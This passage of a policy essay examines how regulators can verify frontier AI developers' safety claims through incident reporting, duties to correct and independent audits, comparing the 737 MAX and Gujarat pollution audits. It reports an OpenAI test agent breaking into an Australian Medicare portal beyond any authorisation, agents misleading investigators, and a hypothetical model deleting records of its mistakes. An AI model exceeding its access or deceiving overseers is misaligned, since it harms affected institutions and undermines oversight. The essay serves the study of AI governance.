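Readers can also try the released model themselves to check claims about what it can do or refuses to do, but they can't repeat Apollo's tests on the version Apollo used.

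Testing effort is especially hard to judge from a published result. Suppose a model has a dangerous weakness that a skilled tester has a 2% chance of finding in any hour of work. Ten hours of testing would find it only 18% of the time, and 200 hours would find it 98% of the time. A developer could truthfully write "our testers found no such weakness" in either case. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined an earlier model, GPT-4o. That suggests a serious effort, but a regulator would also need to know how many hours the testers spent on each danger.

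According to the same report, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability, and before it further develops one rated "Critical". OpenAI assigns the ratings and decides which safeguards are sufficient. A system card usually comes out with the model, so a regulator who disagrees with either decision learns of it too late to influence the release.

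A standard questionnaire makes it harder for a developer to skip a subject, but the developer can still answer briefly. OpenAI answered only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. It also wrote that it runs certain tests in secure environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. An official could not tell from that answer which tests OpenAI ran elsewhere or how soon anyone read the logs. Both details became important in 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website during testing.

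### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reads companies' reports and also lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, selected Boeing employees judged whether much of the design met the FAA's rules, while Boeing continued to pay them. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw it.

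As the programme went on, the FAA delegated more of the work, including approval of MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS became much more powerful after Boeing first described it to the FAA. The original design worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could tilt the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds to correct a handling problem, let a single sensor trigger it and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew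 about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. They blamed mistaken technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. The staff found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the staff found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

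The committee also found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. It found that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups, so the FAA knew too little to assess the system independently. The panel thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a closer review of the new way MCAS used the tail if they had fully understood the system. It also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

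Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, over what Boeing had told the FAA. As the MAX's chief technical pilot, he dealt with the agency officials who set training requirements. In November 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors accused him of afterwards hiding the change to MCAS from the FAA. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of all four fraud charges after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing had already admitted, in a $2.5 billion settlement in January 2021, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

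The acquittal shows how hard it can be to hold one person responsible when knowledge is spread across a large company, but it does not show that Boeing kept the FAA properly informed. A law against lying to regulators does little about an engineer who assumes that someone else has passed on the information.

AI developers have no formal authority to certify models for a regulator, but they often do the same work, because officials rely on developers' assessments of their own models. These assessments can also go out of date in the same way, for example if a developer gives a model new tools after testing it. The FAA had an easier task in one respect, because any of its engineers who saw the figure rise from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have known that MCAS had become more powerful. Few changes to an AI model come with such a clear number.

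### What the law makes developers report

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each covered model, and accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents.

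California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their new models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

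| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
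| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

American incident reports can be very short. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items. Neither list includes the logs or how long the developer took to notice the incident.

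California's frontier AI law covers only a few kinds of incident, so many worrying ones would not qualify for reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes three that do: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Goodwin adds a fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

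Law firms disagree about who must report in California. Davis Wright Tremaine says the duty applies to large frontier developers, while ZwillGen says it applies to all frontier developers.

### A comparison of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary schemes to see whether outsiders could verify the safety claims each one calls for. They recorded how much access to a model each instrument's evidence seemed to require, from asking the model questions, through reading documents, to studying the model's internal workings. They then compared this with the access that outside testers ordinarily had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if outsiders could routinely check its claims, amber if they could do so partly or with better access arrangements, and red if the necessary access was not available to them at scale.

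No instrument was rated entirely green. Singapore's testing scheme was part green and part amber, largely because it covers narrow properties such as bias, which outsiders can measure. Sixteen were amber and three were red: the parts of the EU AI Act on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. A United Nations resolution had no rating.

The colour ratings depend on several debatable judgements. SB 53 is rated red and the EU's rules for the most capable models amber, although both have the same access code because they accept behavioural tests and documents as evidence. Outside testers often have that kind of access already, so SB 53 should arguably be green under Seth and Sankarapu's formal definition. They rated it red because behavioural tests and documents can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives. That is a serious objection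 to relying on such evidence, but it concerns what the evidence can prove, so better access to the same evidence would not answer it.

Seth and Sankarapu refer to four red rows, but their table has only three. They say SB 53 has no system of civil penalties, though the law provides for fines, as Morrison Foerster notes. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the others.

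Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly a judgement about what outsiders should be able to obtain. They tested it by changing the colours of the five most debatable amber entries, and at least 17 of the 21 still had a gap for some kind of claim. This makes their general conclusion fairly secure, but the colours don't reliably show which country has the better law. A regulator could apply the same method to a single rule by listing each claim a developer must make and asking what an outsider would need to see to disprove it.

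### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then got into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data.

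| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff found the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
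| 24 September | Australians learned of it | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of its agents' runs after the Hugging Face attack. At the inquiry, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he admitted that its response "was not good enough" and said it had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

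A legal deadline would have removed OpenAI's reason for waiting. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required it to give notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI gave it. The delay matters because anyone else who found the flaw in the website could have exploited it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours.

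However, the deadlines in California and New York would probably not have applied even if the website had been American, because nobody died or was injured, and the agent got past the website's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. To cover such cases, a law would need to define an incident by what the model did, such as entering a computer system without permission, as well as by how much harm followed.

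A deadline that starts on discovery would not have covered the first 54 days, and it could reward a developer for checking its logs slowly. A regulator could therefore require developers to review risky runs within a set time. It would also need proof of the discovery date, since OpenAI's own records are the only evidence that it learned of the breach in August.

The report also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The Australian government then took more than a week to tell the prime minister's office. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a press report, adds that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. It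 does not say whether Altman knew about the breach at the time. A named government contact and a standard form could have prevented much of the later delay.

### A duty to correct

Early reports are often incomplete, so a short deadline works best when the developer also has a duty to correct them. If the developer later learned anything that could change the decisions of those who received its first report, it would have to tell all of them.

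The public account of the Australian breaches changed considerably in two weeks. In September, Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites, some of it non-public. It isn't clear when OpenAI learned each of these facts or told the government about them. A duty to correct would create a dated record of both.

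Officials also need to know how a developer reached a reassuring conclusion. OpenAI said in its first email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Suppose officials initially thought there was a 20% chance that it had. If the review would have caught such access 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 2%. If it would have caught it only 30% of the time, their estimate should still be about 15%. A useful report would therefore list which logs the company searched, what the company looked for in them and which logs were missing.

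The same duty could have helped with the 737 MAX. If Boeing had been required to send a revised description of MCAS to everyone who had received the original, the certification engineers and training officials would have learned about the 2.5-degree limit in 2016. A regulator could limit the duty to changes that might affect a decision, so that officials don't receive too many trivial updates. For an AI model, these would include any corrected test score and any change that calls for new tests.

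### The case for self-reports

Self-reports can be much faster than outside investigations, because the developer already has the records and the people who understand them. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. At that rate, the US government's AI testing centre would use up its $10 million annual budget in 20 days.

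Developers' own reports can also be more detailed. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had sent instructions through the site's public reporting interface, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. Staff could use these details to find the flaw, and they confirmed it within five days with help from specialist testers. An outside evaluator who had only examined the model could not have told them where to look.

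Self-reports also give prosecutors a written statement to hold the company to, as when Cruise admitted filing a false crash report. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These rules would probably not cover a false statement about a smaller incident like the Medicare breach. The fines are also modest, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer.

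Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to begin with structured transparency and build the evidence for later rules. This is reasonable while nobody knows which rules would work best, but the reports have to be comparable. If one developer counts every unauthorised login and another counts only those that cause damage, a regulator can't learn much from their totals. After a Reuters story about another incident, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

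Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, and it intends to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. This would resemble the EPA's policy on firms that disclose their own violations, and should make companies more willing to report. The protection should not cover a company that reports a breach promptly but then ignores its cause.

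A compulsory system would also be fairer to companies that look hard for problems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, while Anthropic told the inquiry that it knew of none involving Australian government websites. Anthropic's models may have behaved better on those sites, or the company may have searched fewer records. Before treating a low count as a good sign, a regulator should ask each company how many runs it searched, how far back it went and how many known incidents its method would have missed.

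## Auditors: who chooses them, who pays them and what they may see

Regulators can rely less on a developer's own reports if an outside auditor checks them. But in most industries, the audited company picks and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports bad news may lose that client, and other companies may avoid it if they hear it is strict. It can protect its business without lying outright, by taking fewer measurements, accepting a weak explanation or describing a serious fault as a minor one.

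Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They worked with an Indian regulator to create an exception, then measured its effects on the audits and on pollution.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories likely to cause heavy pollution to commission a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

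Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were due such audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, 240 plants stayed under the old rules and 233, chosen at random, moved to a new scheme with four changes:

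- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

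Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

| Late in the second year | Old rules | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, which approximates the share of false passes | 29 points | 5 points |

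Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of their airborne particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat visits found only 19% in that range. Plants in both groups knew when the auditors were coming but not when the colleges were, so some may have cleaned up for the audit. But cleaning up can't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why the gap was so much smaller under the new scheme.

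Under the old rules, a pass was weak evidence that a plant's reading was within the limit. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and that auditors pass every reading within the limit. Auditors under the old rules also passed about 65% of readings over the limit, so a pass was about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one over it, and should have raised the regulator's confidence to only 61%. Under the new scheme, auditors passed about 14% of readings over the limit, so a pass should have raised it to 88%.

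Better auditors were not the main reason for the improvement. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules over the two years and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off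 its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeat measurements deter auditors less if a reputation for leniency still wins them clients, and neither change helps if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from the others, because the bonus began a year later. Reported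 pollution under the new scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started, which suggests that it had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

A government that copied only one part of the scheme could not count on the same result. It also could not count on the result lasting indefinitely, because the experiment ran for two years and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

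AI auditors would face at least as strong a temptation to please clients. Few companies develop frontier models, so an auditor with four such clients could lose a quarter of its income by offending one. But repeating an AI audit is harder than repeating a pollution reading, because two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

### Returning auditors, training and team make-up

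Research on factory working conditions shows that the choice of individual auditors matters too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries that made goods such as clothes and toys for international brands. Auditors looked for violations such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 per audit.

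| Audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer than with a completely new team |
| The factory or its agent paid | 8% fewer than when the brand paid |
| The team was all women | 6% more than an all-male team |
| The team had both men and women | 7% more than an all-male team |
| The best-trained member had taken one more in-house course | 2% more |

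Teams with more experience at the company also recorded more violations, but each extra year added fewer. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Auditors recorded slightly more violations on surprise visits, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. The auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent lenient auditors to better factories. But the study is observational, and nobody repeated the audits to find out how many violations there really were, so a team that recorded more may have been more observant or just stricter about minor problems.

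The effect of who paid looks small compared with the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the auditors all worked for one large company with a reputation to protect. In Gujarat, the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. This suggests that letting plants choose their auditors may compromise audits more than payment alone, although the comparison is rough because the two studies measure very different things.

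The finding about returning auditors is hard to apply to AI, where an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better in complex settings. California's greenhouse gas rules, which Short and colleagues mention, let a company keep the same verification firm for up to six years. An AI regulator could let a developer keep the same audit firm for a few years and require the firm to rotate its team gradually, as an agency could with its own staff.

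### Four levels of assurance

Outside assessments of AI companies range from a few days of testing to long investigations with access to internal records, and a reader may not know which kind supports a reassuring statement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose labelling each assessment with one of four "AI Assurance Levels". They want auditors to check a developer's claims and practices, using deep but secure access to non-public information.

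- **AAL-1** is the most thorough form of current practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, so that it relies less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
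- **AAL-3** leaves fewer of the company's claims on trust and extends to the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

An auditor might examine the model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions, and might interview staff. How much access the auditor gets should depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance.

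Ruling out deception is demanding because a dishonest company can prepare whatever the auditor has agreed to examine. Suppose a developer says it has shut down a dangerous model but keeps using it internally. Testing the public model would not reveal this, and neither would reading documents the developer had selected or talking to staff who didn't know. The auditor would need to account for what all the company's computers were doing, speak freely to the people who run them and confirm that nobody had altered the records. An auditor who can't do this can only give a conclusion that holds if the company has told the truth about everything the auditor did not check.

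A regulator should therefore ask for the level of an audit as well as its result. A clean AAL-1 audit may be good evidence of how the tested system behaves, but it is weak evidence that the company has nothing to hide. Because a developer may change its model soon after an audit, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

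They regard payment by the audited company as a risk and say that alternatives "should also be urgently explored". In the meantime, they would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. However, none of the eight next steps they recommend would itself stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors.

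One of those steps is a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised the auditors of American public companies since a series of accounting scandals. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power before the experiment, and auditors still passed plants that were over the limit. To punish bad auditors, the new body would first have to find bad audits, for example by redoing part of each auditor's work without warning.

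Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain if audits became compulsory, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully. But the paper also describes what a lower-level audit leaves unchecked, and this limits what such organisations can claim for their own work.

### Illinois and California

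According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The requirement takes effect in January 2028 for developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets developers choose their own auditors.

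| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new scheme | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| Limit on repeat audits | Three years running | New random draw each year | None in the audit clause |
| Repeat checks | Hardly any | 20% of readings | None in the audit clause |
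| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy |

Illinois bans the most obvious conflicts of interest by forbidding the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other. It also requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still hope that the developer will hire it again next year. In this respect the Illinois law is closer to Gujarat's old rules than to the new scheme, and it lacks even the old rules' three-year limit.

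The law entitles the auditor to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read these full versions on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must report its methods and conflicts of interest, any significant departures from the law, and the quality of the developer's internal controls.

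However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, one of which is to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. As under the White House Accord, a company with weak standards could get a clean report. The state may also see less than the auditor does. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for the report itself, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

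Accurate audits reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly at plants that risked losing their electricity. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These maximums are modest and match New York's. A critical report might hurt a developer more than a fine by alarming customers and insurers, which is a good reason to limit what the developer can black out.

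AB 1405, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have made AI auditors register with a state agency, which would have published a list of them and accepted complaints. The register would have made bad auditors easier to trace, but companies would still have chosen and paid their own. The original version of SB 813, another Californian bill introduced that year, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that volunteered for certification would have gained some protection from lawsuits. They would have had a reason to pick the most lenient body, so the scheme would have depended on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw that body's approval. Neither bill became law in 2025. When Illinois acted on audits, Latham & Watkins found no equivalent duty in California or New York.

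Illinois could adopt the most important part of the Gujarat scheme without spending public money on audits. The state would keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one for each developer, set the fee and collect it from the developer. The state would also need to pay somebody to repeat some of the auditors' work. Companies that signed the White House Accord also hire their own auditors, and they could volunteer for the same arrangement.

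### The question in New York

In October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, who were under oath, to commit to withholding any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. The newspaper ABC Color reports their answers but does not record a clear yes or a clear refusal from any of them.

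OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said the company would not release models it did not consider safe, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again. Dwyer also said its evaluations involved third parties and the American and British governments. Anthropic's Logan Graham called independent evaluations one of the most important parts of the process. Meta's Shane Cahill described a safety system with several layers. Google's Alice Friend said the science was not yet rigorous enough to support precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks.

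Dwyer's answer leaves the decision with OpenAI, because the company can still consider a model safe after an outsider has failed it. But a company could reasonably refuse to make an unconditional promise. An outsider could use a badly designed test, or a rival could influence the outsider, and Friend's point about weak science applies to outsiders' tests as well as the company's. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit while protecting its conclusions from undue influence.

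Menin could therefore have asked a narrower question, which was whether each company would accept an auditor chosen by a public body from an approved list, answer the auditor's findings in writing, and delay release until that body had read the findings and the reply. A company that objected would have to say whether it disliked the choice of auditor, the delay or the loss of control over the decision. Dwyer acknowledged at the hearing that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to guarantee safety, so OpenAI would find it hard to oppose such a rule on principle.

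### Scarce experts, leaks and checklists

Few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for its developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues list the supply of auditors among the most urgent problems and suggest that organisations pool their specialists. The shortage makes it harder to find an auditor with no ties to the developer, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose. If only four firms are qualified, a developer that chooses freely can hire the most lenient one every time, whereas a random draw would give it a one in four chance of getting that firm. Short and colleagues found that training courses made more difference than graduate degrees, so agencies may be able to train people fairly quickly, although checking a factory's fire exits is much easier than investigating a model.

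The risk of leaks is a more serious objection, and it also applies to disclosure to officials. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers in similar ways. Brundage and colleagues also suggest AI-generated summaries for information too sensitive to share at all. These would need careful checking, because AI agents often misled the investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that controlled the system writing the summaries would also regain some control over what the auditor learned.

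Tight security also makes an audit harder to check. Auditors who leave the building without notes can't show anyone else the basis for their conclusions, and a second team can't easily repeat their work. The developer could store everything the auditors read and wrote in a sealed file that only the regulator may open.

Audits can also become a matter of ticking boxes. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, hundreds of workers died there in a fire, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. The standard already prohibited both, so a longer checklist would not have helped. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures rather than confirm the ones a company prefers, which would at least make it harder for the company to rehearse for an audit.

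A regulator can also test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could ask a government testing institute to build a model with a known hidden flaw, or arrange for a few senior people at a developer to leave a harmless gap in its access controls. Auditors who missed the flaw would lose their place on the approved list. These tests would partly replace repeat measurements, which are much easier to make at a factory than at an AI developer, but they would show only whether auditors can find the kinds of fault the regulator knows how to plant.

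## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 some developers began to let outside assessors work in their offices for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. These embedded evaluators can find problems that an auditor working from a list of questions would not have known to ask about, but their chances of doing so depend on the terms the developer grants them.

### What embedding adds

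*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Internal evidence can fill some of the gaps. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees, which was more than most outsiders get. However, METR still had to know what to ask, and Anthropic chose which documents to share.

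Embedded evaluators may also be able to study unreleased models. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so tests of its released products may reveal little about the systems its staff rely on.

The greatest advantage of embedding evaluators in a company is probably that they can discover problems by accident. Suppose a developer restarts a training run because the model has started deleting records of its mistakes. An outsider who asks how the finished model did on its safety tests will get a true answer that leaves out the restart. An evaluator who shares an office with the engineers may hear one of them complain about the lost week, find the restart in the logs and ask what happened. A developer that chooses which documents evaluators see and who may talk to them removes much of this advantage, even if it answers every question honestly.

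### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then published a single report covering all four.

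The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But a company could withdraw without any public mention until it had approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had withdrawn because it disliked the findings, readers would not have known, and a report on the remaining four might have made the industry look safer than it was.

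Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. As in the later investigation at OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including how often it contested redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but given these admissions, the report is a poor guide for regulators to which of the four companies was the most careful.

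### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as a first step. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and committed to "employee-like access", according to Mother Jones.

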